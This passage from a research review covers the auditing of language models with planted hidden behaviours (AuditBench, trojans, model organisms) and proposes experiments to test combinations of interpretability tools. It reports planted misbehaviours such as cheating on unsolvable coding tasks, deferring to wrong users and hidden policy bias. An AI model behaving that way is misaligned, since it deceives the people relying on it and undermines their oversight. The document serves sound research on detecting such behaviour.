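| Transcripts | KTO | −3.8 |

The gains and losses almost cancel out, but honesty steering lowers the average considerably. It was 13.2 points worse than chat alone, so the other four tools must have averaged about 3 points better. On the document models hardened with SFT, honesty steering was 11 points worse than chat alone, while the other four averaged about 11 points better. Most of that gain came from the activation oracles and the second kind of steering. The SAE and the logit lens helped little on any kind of model.

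The pattern may partly reflect how the researchers tuned the tools. They chose settings, such as steering strength, using 12 of the models, all hardened with SFT. A tool tuned on those models may well do worse on the KTO models, even if the KTO models are otherwise no harder to investigate.

The success of the best black-box tool, scaffolded text completion, also depended on the kind of model. It succeeded on 86.6% of runs with document models hardened with SFT and 82.6% with those hardened with KTO. Its overall average was 58.0%, which implies a rate of only about 31% on the transcript models. Asking a model to continue a raw text may work especially well when the behaviour came from raw documents. On transcript models hardened with KTO, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and the best improved on it by just 2.1 points. If a real model's unwanted behaviour resembles these cases,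 an auditor who chose a tool by its overall average would gain almost nothing.

### Why useful evidence fails to help

An ideal investigator could never do worse with an extra tool, because it could ignore the output. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, prove this for an investigator who has to predict a model's answer Y to a new input X. Let D be the answers the investigator has already seen, V the model's own explanation and W the new tool's output. For the best possible predictor,

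0 ≤ (accuracy with W) − (accuracy without W) ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X)),

where I measures how much W reveals about Y that D, V and X do not. If I is 0.02 nats, a unit of information, the tool can improve accuracy by at most √0.01, or 10 percentage points. If I is zero, the tool cannot help anyone.

The lower limit assumes that using W leaves D and V unchanged, which may not hold under AuditBench's limited budget. Sheshadri and colleagues checked what the tools revealed by running them on fixed prompts without the agent. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 read all of a tool's outputs together and made ten predictions. In another, a judge who knew the planted behaviour decided which outputs were strong evidence for it. Some tools did well on these tests but did not help the agent, a difference called the tool-to-agent gap.

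Sometimes the agent barely used the tool. It never called text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. The agent with ordinary text completion succeeded in only about 15% of runs on behaviours that the scaffolded version reliably revealed in document models. When it had prefilling, it often supplied opening words that the model would probably have written anyway. An unused tool does little harm, but its marginal value will be close to zero however much it could have revealed.

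Noisy tools did more harm because they drew the agent away from better strategies. One such tool, honesty steering, adds the difference between a model's activations on an honest response and on a dishonest one. The steered replies often described faults the models did not have, and the agent investigated those faults instead of exploring further. The agent could not easily ignore this tool, because every chat message in the steering configurations returned a steered reply alongside the ordinary one. This format does not explain the harm by itself, since the other steering tool used it too and was among the best white-box tools. That tool used the difference in activations between an opening that invites a confession and a bland one such as "I'd be happy to help with that."

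The agent also failed to turn relevant evidence into the right hypothesis, as happened with the SAE's clue about the model that cheated on impossible programming problems. Another model became increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this change directly, but the agent interpreted it as sycophancy.

But SAE evidence did help in one case. A document model hardened with SFT was biased against AI regulation, and the agent found this in only one of 16 runs with chat alone. The SAE returned units about AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy and find the bias in eight runs. Asking about the topic was enough to bring out this bias, but the cheating model cheated only when a problem had no solution, so asking it about programming was not enough. An SAE unit that names a topic may therefore help most when raising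 that topic is enough to trigger the behaviour.

Other tools did better than the SAE even for the model biased against regulation. Activation oracles led to success in 14 of 16 runs, and scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion each in 15. For the model that praised Anthropic researchers, none of the white-box tools helped. Scaffolded user sampling made the model write messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies. The agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs with the document model and 14 of 16 with the transcript model, both hardened with SFT.

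### Two behaviours and one auditing program

For each of the 56 models, Sheshadri and colleagues ran Petri on 106 standard instructions, three times each, and kept the 50 transcripts that a judge scored as most concerning or bizarre. The agent could read short summaries of all 50 and open any transcript in full.

The overall success rates suggest that Petri made the agent slightly worse, but the effect is more complicated for two behaviours. One set of models defers to users even when the users are wrong, and another withholds information from users who might harm animals. Each row in the table covers four models, with 16 runs per model.

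| Behaviour | Chat alone | Chat and Petri | Better configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferring to users | 17 of 64 | 41 of 64 | 41 of 64 |
| Protecting animals | 60 of 64 | 37 of 64 | 60 of 64 |
| Both | 77 of 128 | 78 of 128 | 101 of 128 |

Adding Petri produced 24 more successes on the first behaviour and 23 fewer on the second, so it looks redundant from the totals, with a net gain of one success in 128 runs. Someone who knew which configuration to use for each behaviour would succeed in 101 runs, or 79%, compared with about 60% for either configuration alone. The two sources of evidence are complementary, but the agent loses the benefit by focusing on one and neglecting the other.

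The transcripts suggest how this happened. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone. Half of the agents with summaries used their questions to test ideas from Petri, such as whether the model was trying to preserve itself. Agents without Petri almost never raised self-preservation. Petri's standard instructions mostly concern opportunities for serious sabotage, so the summaries pointed agents towards a kind of misbehaviour that the researchers had mostly not planted.

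An investigator cannot choose the better configuration for each behaviour without already knowing the behaviour. A more practical option is to run one agent with Petri and one without, and keep both sets of predictions. If the runs were independent for each behaviour, at least one of the two agents would succeed about 85% of the time. Two agents with chat alone would reach 73%, but two with Petri would also reach about 85%. So most of the improvement over a single run with Petri could come from making a second attempt rather than from using different tools.

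These figures are probably too high, particularly for two runs with Petri. Some of the four models in each group may be much harder than others, and every Petri agent investigating the same model reads the same 50 transcripts. Keeping two sets of predictions also raises the number of guesses from 10 to 20.

The two behaviours are also atypical. Based on the overall rates, the agent succeeded on the other 12 in about 31% of runs with chat alone and 26% with Petri. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that Petri can complement ordinary questioning, particularly for behaviours that emerge over several turns, but that its standard instructions limit what it can find.

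### Better scaffolding and stronger agents

The tool-to-agent gap might be a temporary weakness of the agents rather than a lasting problem with combining tools. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that it may narrow as agents become more capable. They also found that scaffolding mattered as much as the tool it supported. It raised the success rates of the three sampling tools from about 35% to between 52% and 58%. The SAE also had simple scaffolding. It returned units from 50 fixed prompts, after another language model had removed units about grammar or formatting and groups of units with no common theme.

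It is unclear how much of the gain came from helping the agent use the tools. Each call to a scaffolded tool ran up to 100 prompts, so the agent also saw many more of the model's responses. Sheshadri and colleagues did not test a scaffolded version of ordinary chat. That control would show how much a large, varied set of prompts helps without prefilling, user sampling or text completion.

Zhong and colleagues used a stronger agent to test the interpretation of tool outputs more directly. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, according to hidden rules. Each rule used one to four of ten facts in the prompt. They gave a GPT-5.1 model a target model's answers to ten prompts, sometimes with one tool's output for the same prompts, and had it infer a rule. Another model used that rule to predict the remaining answers.

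Every agent received the same examples, so agents that used a tool did not see fewer of the model's answers. Some target models had learned to explain their true rule, some gave no explanation, and some confidently described a false rule. When the explanations were true, asking for them worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When they were missing or false, gradient-based attribution raised accuracy by 3 to 5 points. SAEs, the logit lens and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues found that attribution scores reflected which facts affected the decision, whereas the other tools mostly reflected which facts and values were in the prompt. An automated search through 78 further experiments found only modest improvements.

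#### Predicting the behaviour of ordinary models

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested still stronger agents on behaviours that nobody had planted. They ran ordinary language models on thousands of prompts, looked for surprising responses and changed parts of the prompts to find the causes. In one case, the open model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of the function randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming the inputs to a and b reduced this to one in 30, so the original names had apparently misled the model.

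An agent then had to predict whether a particular change to the prompt would affect the behaviour. The correct answer was "yes" if the change altered the frequency of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and "no" if it altered it by at most 15. Some agents saw only the conversation, while others could also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE.

None of the three tools improved the predictions, whether the agent was Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Fable 5 also spent a night adjusting the prompts and settings for each tool and found no improvement. The agents used the tools, but the successes were offset by outputs that left out the relevant information or misled the agent. In one success, an NLA helped with the randomNum error by describing a number "between min and max".

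The failure differs from AuditBench's tool-to-agent gap. The outputs usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the resulting behaviour, which the agent could already see in the conversation, but they rarely connected the two. Among changes that affected the behaviour, the NLA's output explicitly stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases. A stronger agent may get better at recognising evidence, but that does not help if the tool did not return it. The study therefore does not rule out that stronger agents would have done better with the tools in AuditBench.

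Stronger agents may also need the tools less. Karvonen and colleagues reviewed four cases in which NLAs had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour, such as answering an English prompt in Russian because of faulty training data. Claude Opus could guess the cause in all four from a description of the behaviour alone. As agents improve, their success without a tool may therefore rise at least as fast as their success with it, so the tool's marginal value would stay the same or shrink.

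Planted behaviours may make tools look more useful than they would be in an ordinary audit. Training a model on a narrow behaviour often leaves unusual concepts in its activations, even on unrelated prompts, and an agent can search for anything that seems out of place. By contrast, in the behaviours that Karvonen and colleagues studied, the cause was usually an ordinary part of the prompt. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) also reports that the training method strongly affects how interpretable a planted behaviour is.

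*How to train your model organism* (2026) examines this dependence in models with planted biases in a clinical setting. Among models with a gender bias, one white-box tool revealed less about the bias in those that kept more of the original model's chat quality (correlation −0.40). The study also counts tool use against its agent's limit of 15 turns. Each request to a white-box tool uses two turns, so an agent that makes three requests has nine left for everything else.

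Karvonen and colleagues excluded steering and other interventions because these could approximate the experiment whose result the agent was supposed to predict. They also studied simpler behaviours than those that concern auditors most. In a shorter account of the work, they argue that tools that read activations can still provide evidence about internal states, such as whether a model suspects it is being tested. But they note that most case studies in developers' published safety reports do not show what an investigator could have concluded from the transcript alone. Without that comparison, readers generally cannot tell how much evidence the interpretability tool added.

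## Why few benchmarks test combinations, and what one would need

Räuker and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had thoroughly studied how interpretability methods interact, and they hoped new benchmarks would encourage such work. Several benchmarks have appeared since, but most score one tool at a time. One competition has accepted combinations, and at least one recent benchmark could test them with little extra work.

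### What current benchmarks score

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) scores more than 200 SAEs, each as a separate entry, on eight measures, some of which use several tools. For one measure, the researchers train a probe to recognise professions from data in which profession and gender are correlated, so the probe learns both. They then ablate the SAE units most associated with gender and check whether the probe gets better at recognising professions. This test uses a probe, an SAE and ablation, but only the SAE changes between entries, so the scores can't show what the probe and ablation contribute.

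*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tests methods for detecting a named concept in a language model's activations and for steering the model towards it, using 500 concepts sampled for each of four layers in two Gemma models. Methods such as subtracting the average activations without a concept from the average with it did best at detection, while prompting the model did best at steering. An investigator could sensibly use one for each job, but the benchmark scores detection and steering separately and has no joint score for the pair. The closest thing to a combination is a method introduced in the same paper, which was competitive on both tasks. It trains one direction on the objectives of a probe and a steering vector together.

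AuditBench is a set of 56 language models with planted behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues gave their agent either chat alone or chat and one of 12 tools, so they never tested two of the 12 together. The benchmark does allow combinations, because the released agent accepts any set of tools. *How to train your model organism* recommends evaluating white-box tools together with black-box outputs, since an auditor who can read activations can almost certainly prompt the model as well. Its agent sees each white-box readout next to the model's ordinary response. This setup measures what a white-box tool adds to ordinary responses, but not what it adds to another white-box tool.

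### Combinations in the MIB competition

The main exception is the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*). Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built it to compare different kinds of methods, because earlier benchmarks had mostly covered one class of methods or a few tasks. In one of its two tracks, entrants search a language model for the circuit that performs a task. They can submit a list with a score for each connection in the model, and they can combine any number of methods to produce it.

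The organisers turn the list into circuits of several sizes, keeping from 0.1% to 50% of the model's connections. They give everything outside the circuit the activations that an altered version of the question would produce. Let m be the margin by which the model prefers the right answer to the answer for the altered question. The faithfulness of a circuit C is

f(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)],

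where N is the full model and ∅ is the model with every component replaced. A value of 1 means that the circuit prefers the right answer exactly as strongly as the full model does. If C_k is the circuit that keeps a share k of the connections, the two measures are

CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk,

both taken from k = 0 to 1 and estimated from the sizes tested. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher for circuits that do the task well. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is lower for circuits that behave like the full model. CPR can exceed 1 because a circuit may leave out components that work against the right answer.

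Three teams entered eight circuit methods in the 2025 competition, which Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) describe in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*. Mondorf and colleagues entered their combinations, the most successful of which merged three fast methods with a slower one. Nikankin and colleagues instead improved how connections are selected, for example by discarding those whose scores changed sign when they resampled the data. The table compares both entries to the strongest fast method on two tasks, working out which person in a sentence receives something and answering simple multiple-choice questions.

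| Entry | Measure | GPT-2, recipient | Qwen-2.5, recipient | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest fast method alone | CPR | 1.89 | 1.73 | 1.15 |
| Combination of four methods | CPR | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 |
| Improved selection | CPR | 1.89 | 1.71 | 1.04 |
| Strongest fast method alone | CMD | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Combination of four methods | CMD | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Improved selection | CMD | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

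The combination had the best CPR of any entry on two of the pairs and tied for first on the third with a simpler combination from the same team. The entries had similar CMD scores, and Arad and colleagues conclude that there is no clear winner across the two measures. If f averages 1.83, its average distance from 1 is at least 0.83, so the high CPR and the low CMD cannot belong to the same circuits, and the organisers must have selected different connections for each measure. The combination was therefore best at finding circuits that do the task more strongly than the full model, which is different from explaining how the full model does it.

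The comparison also favoured the combination because Mondorf and colleagues tuned the slower method separately for each pair of model and task, and ran four methods where the baseline ran one. Arad and colleagues did not compare running times. Mondorf and colleagues entered only the three compulsory pairs out of 11, so it is unclear whether the gain would hold on the larger models.

In the other track, entrants look for the part of a layer's activations that represents a given variable, such as the continent a city is in. The baselines include a combination that did not help. One method learns which neurons to change to alter the variable, and in Gemma-2 it had the intended effect on the continent 66% of the time. Applied to SAE units instead of neurons, it worked 64% of the time. When the variable was the answer to a multiple-choice question, adding the SAE lowered the success rate from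 84% to 73%. Mueller and colleagues conclude that SAE units were no better than neurons for this purpose.

### Explanations for the gap

Researchers may study new methods because those are easier to publish than comparisons of old ones. Casper and colleagues introduced two new tools along with their trojan benchmark, and AxBench also introduced a new method. But nobody seems to have measured this incentive. The MIB competition is mild evidence that the format of a benchmark may matter more than the rewards for publishing, because once the format allowed combinations, one of only three teams in the circuit track entered them and did well.

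Another explanation is that researchers rarely know a network's real circuit. Mueller and colleagues point out that if they knew it, they could calculate how much of it a method recovers and how much else the method wrongly includes, so they trained one extra network to implement a known circuit. On a scale where a perfect ranking of the network's connections scores 1, a random ranking scored 0.44. Five related methods scored between 0.71 and 0.81, and the lowest was the fast method that had done best overall on ordinary language models. This is only one network, but it suggests that a good score on the usual measures does not guarantee that a method has found the right circuit. The competition results include no scores for combinations on this network.

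SAE researchers have the same problem. *SynthSAEBench* solves it for them with artificial activations, but these don't come from a real model or real text. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, could not use them to check two of SAEBench's measures, because one requires natural text and the other requires a real language model. Exemplar analysis and steering would be impossible with them for the same reasons.

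The lack of a known true answer makes every tool hard to evaluate, so it can't fully explain why researchers test tools one at a time. However, it makes combinations even harder to evaluate. Without the answer, a researcher can still judge an SAE by its reconstructions and a probe by its accuracy, but neither reconstruction nor accuracy measures how well the two work together.

Differences in output add to this problem. Even the circuit methods that Mondorf and colleagues combined produced scores that had to be converted. The slow method scores each connection from 0 to 1 without indicating whether it helps or hurts, so they had to recover the sign before averaging. They also tried a method whose scores for all the connections into a component add up to 1, which required rescaling the others, but left it out because it did clearly worse than the baseline. A picture, a list of words and a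 probe's accuracy have much less in common than these scores do.

This is probably the best explanation of why benchmarks that score a tool's output directly rarely test combinations. It does not apply to the trojan survey or AuditBench, which score the investigator's conclusion. An investigator can use any mixture of pictures, words and numbers and still name one trigger.

Some tools work only on certain networks. *Differential Auditing for Undesired Behavior* describes games in which one team trained two similar networks, one with a hidden harmful behaviour, and another team had to identify which network had it. On image classifiers, the second team tried random noise, comparisons of the two networks, attribution and adversarial attacks. When the team had hints, the attacks identified the right network every time. When the researchers moved on to language models, they found few comparable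 methods. This makes it difficult to check whether a combination that works well on image classifiers also helps with language models. But it can't explain the lack of combination tests on networks where many tools already work, such as the classifier in the trojan survey, which had nine.

Cost was a more serious obstacle for that survey. With 100 people per condition, testing the 36 pairs would have required 3,600 more people, and testing all 512 subsets would have required 51,200 in total. CLIP was not a good enough substitute for people. AI agents have since made repeated investigations much easier, although Sheshadri and colleagues still describe their agent runs as expensive.

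### The cost of testing every combination

With n tools there are 2ⁿ subsets and n(n − 1)/2 pairs. AuditBench's design has 12 tools besides chat and uses 896 runs per configuration, and the table extends it to more combinations. The last column counts only the 25,000 tokens the agent writes in each run, not tool outputs or the compute used to run the models under investigation.

| Design | Configurations | Runs | Tokens written by the agent |
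|---|---|---|---|
| Chat alone and each tool singly | 13 | 11,648 | 0.29 billion |
| All pairs | 66 | 59,136 | 1.5 billion |
| All subsets | 4,096 | 3,670,016 | 92 billion |

Testing every subset would take 315 times as many runs as the original experiment, which is a good reason not to do it, but testing selected pairs would take far fewer. AuditBench already supplies three of the four success rates needed to estimate each pair's interaction, so each new pair needs only 896 more runs. Combining each of the three scaffolded tools with each of the two best white-box tools, activation oracles and steering based on prefilled answers, would take 5,376 runs, less than half as many as the original experiment.

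### Why interactions need more data

A tool's marginal value is a difference between two success rates, while an interaction involves four. Suppose that each rate comes from n independent runs, and that the result of a single run has variance σ². Each rate then has variance σ²/n. Variances add whether the rates themselves are added or subtracted, so

variance of S(A) − S(none) = 2σ²/n,

variance of S(AB) − S(A) − S(B) + S(none) = 4σ²/n.

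The estimate of the interaction has twice the variance of the estimate of the marginal value, so measuring it with the same precision takes twice as many runs per configuration. It also needs four configurations instead of two, which makes the total number of runs four times as large. If the interaction is half the size of the marginal value, detecting it equally reliably takes four times as many runs again, or 16 times as many in total.

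With success rates around 40% and 896 runs per configuration, the standard error is 2.3 percentage points for a marginal value and 3.3 points for an interaction. An experiment that added tool pairs to AuditBench would have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of about 9 points but miss most smaller ones. More runs on the same 56 models would reduce this error but would not show whether the result holds for other behaviours.

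Noisy scores can be a problem even without an agent. Chanin ran SAEBench's measures five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. One test removes gender information from a profession probe. With ten units ablated, the average score on this test was 0.174, and two single scores had to differ by at least 0.031 for the difference to be reliable. For an interaction calculated from four such scores, the threshold would be √2 times as large, about 0.044, or a quarter of the average score.

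### An experiment with eight conditions

A first experiment could use one image classifier and three tools: feature synthesis, exemplars and probes. Turning each tool on or off gives eight conditions. The classifier would contain 32 trojans, each making it output a particular wrong class when a trigger is present. As in the trojan survey, the investigators would know the wrong class and try to name the trigger.

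All three tools can address this question. Synthesis and exemplar analysis would both target the score for the wrong class, excluding photographs that show that class. The researchers would also choose several hundred concepts in advance, train a probe for each, and list the concepts whose directions most increase the class score.

The trojans should differ in which tools can reveal them. Exemplars can reveal a trigger only if the photograph collection includes it, and a probe can identify one only if it is on the list of concepts. Eight triggers would therefore appear in both the collection and the list, eight only in the collection, eight only in the list, and eight in neither. The experiment would then show whether a second tool helps when the first can't reveal the trigger, and whether it distracts people when the first is already enough.

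Investigators would see 12 items for each trojan in every condition, to keep the amount of evidence constant. An item is one image, or one concept with its score. In the condition without tools, they would see random photographs with the network's predictions.

| Condition | Synthesised images | Exemplars | Probed concepts | Random photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
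| Synthesis | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exemplars | 0 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Probes | 0 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Synthesis and exemplars | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Synthesis and probes | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Exemplars and probes | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| All three | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Each of 120 investigators would have three minutes per trojan and would see each trojan only once, because they might remember the answer. The researchers would divide the trojans into eight blocks of four, with one of each kind in every block, and the investigators into eight groups of 15. They would rotate the conditions so that each group uses a different condition for each block. Every investigator would then use all eight conditions, and 15 investigators would examine each trojan in each condition, so differences between investigators or between trojans would largely cancel out.

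This design produces 3,840 answers, 480 per condition, and takes 192 person-hours. Casper and colleagues collected 12,000 answers about their trojans. If the answers are independent, the standard error is at most 1.6 points for a tool's average marginal value, because every answer contributes to the estimate. It is at most 3.2 points for the interaction between two tools, averaged over the presence and absence of the third. It is 6.5 points for the interaction among all three, so the design could detect only a large one.

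Because the budget is fixed, people in the pair conditions see only half as many items from each tool, so a negative interaction could come from that reduction rather than from a conflict between the tools. The fairest comparison in this design is between a pair and the better of its two tools, each with 12 items in total. To measure what happens when an investigator keeps all the evidence from the first tool and adds another, researchers could add four conditions in which the pairs and the full set supply 12 items from each tool. This would make the experiment 50% larger.

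AI agents could run the same eight conditions. With 16 runs per trojan in each condition, this would take 4,096 runs, about a third of the number in AuditBench. If 32 trojans reduced the network's accuracy too much, the researchers could divide them among a few copies of the network and use every copy in all eight conditions.

### Fractional designs for more tools

With more tools, researchers can test a carefully chosen fraction of the subsets. The saving comes at a price, which is easiest to see with three tools. Suppose researchers test only the four conditions A, B, C and ABC. They could estimate A's effect as

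½[S(A) + S(ABC)] − ½[S(B) + S(C)].

If the tools' effects simply add up, the formula gives the right answer. But if B and C have an interaction of 10 points, it appears in S(ABC) and makes the formula overestimate A's effect by 5 points. Statisticians say that A's effect and the interaction between B and C are aliased. Running only half of an eight-condition design is therefore a poor way to look for synergy.

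The problem is smaller with five tools, which have 32 subsets. Researchers can test just the 16 subsets with an even number of tools: no tools, the ten pairs and the five sets of four. This design aliases each pair's interaction only with the interaction of the other three tools. If interactions among three or more tools are negligible, these 16 conditions are enough to estimate the average effect of every tool and the interaction of every pair.

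For AuditBench's 12 tools, a standard design that tests 256 of the 4,096 subsets can estimate all 66 pair interactions separately from one another and from the tools' average effects. Running each subset once on each model would take 14,336 runs, only 23% more than the original experiment. The standard error for each pair's interaction would be about 1.7 points, roughly half that of the much larger experiment with all 66 pairs, because every run helps to estimate every effect.

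However, the two designs measure somewhat different things. In the fractional design the agent has six tools on average, so the estimates show how two tools interact when the agent has several others to choose from. Interactions among three or more tools may also matter, as they did for step-by-step reasoning in Liu's experiments. A fractional design is therefore most useful for finding promising combinations, which researchers can then test in a full design with fewer tools.

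### Whether planted flaws are realistic

All of these designs depend on planted flaws, and a combination that finds planted flaws may not find natural ones. Casper and colleagues warn that networks tend to learn trojans very strongly, so finding them may be much easier than ordinary debugging. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that narrow training may likewise make planted behaviours easier to find in language models. They also did not remove the original model's own oddities, so their agent could find a real problem and get no credit for it. In *How to train your model organism*, black-box success had a correlation of 0.79 with how often the models stated their planted bias. A benchmark's difficulty can therefore depend heavily on a side effect of the planting method.

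If planted flaws are too easy, a benchmark may not even rank combinations correctly. In AuditBench, the same white-box tools helped on models trained in one way and hurt on models trained in another. It would be safer to plant flaws by several methods and trust only the interactions that appear with most of them. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, used a method closer to ordinary training. They altered the data for only 5% of the prompts in two ordinary training sets, which was enough to give a model traits such as overconfidence.

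Researchers can also include flaws that nobody planted in a benchmark. Bhalla and colleagues found that training on Dolci, a widely used set of preferred and rejected answers, made a model easier to talk out of its safeguards. Karvonen and colleagues, who tested tools on natural behaviours, say it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours also helps with natural ones. They gave their agents one tool at a time, but the same test would work with two.

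### Whether single tools should come first

Some researchers may think it premature to test pairs while the rankings of single tools are still unsettled. AxBench, for example, found that SAEs were not competitive at steering. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) then brought their steering performance close to that of LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, by using a supervised procedure to select and label SAE units. Chanin compared four variants of one type of SAE, training each with three random seeds, and found that only seven of 34 measures separated the variants with confidence. On several of the others, each seed produced a different winner.

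The eight-condition experiment includes each tool alone, so it would also help rank single tools. But a ranking of single tools does not identify the best pair. In the trojan survey, the pair that found all eight patch and natural-object trojans included a tool that ranked only fourth on its own. Jørgensen and Hansen's improvement also came from what they used alongside the SAE, so even a single tool's score depends partly on what is used with it.

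The objection is more convincing for tools that do not yet work properly. Adding a tool with the wrong settings could lower the success rate and look like interference. Researchers should first tune each tool on flaws not used in the main experiment, and leave out any tool that still reveals nothing.
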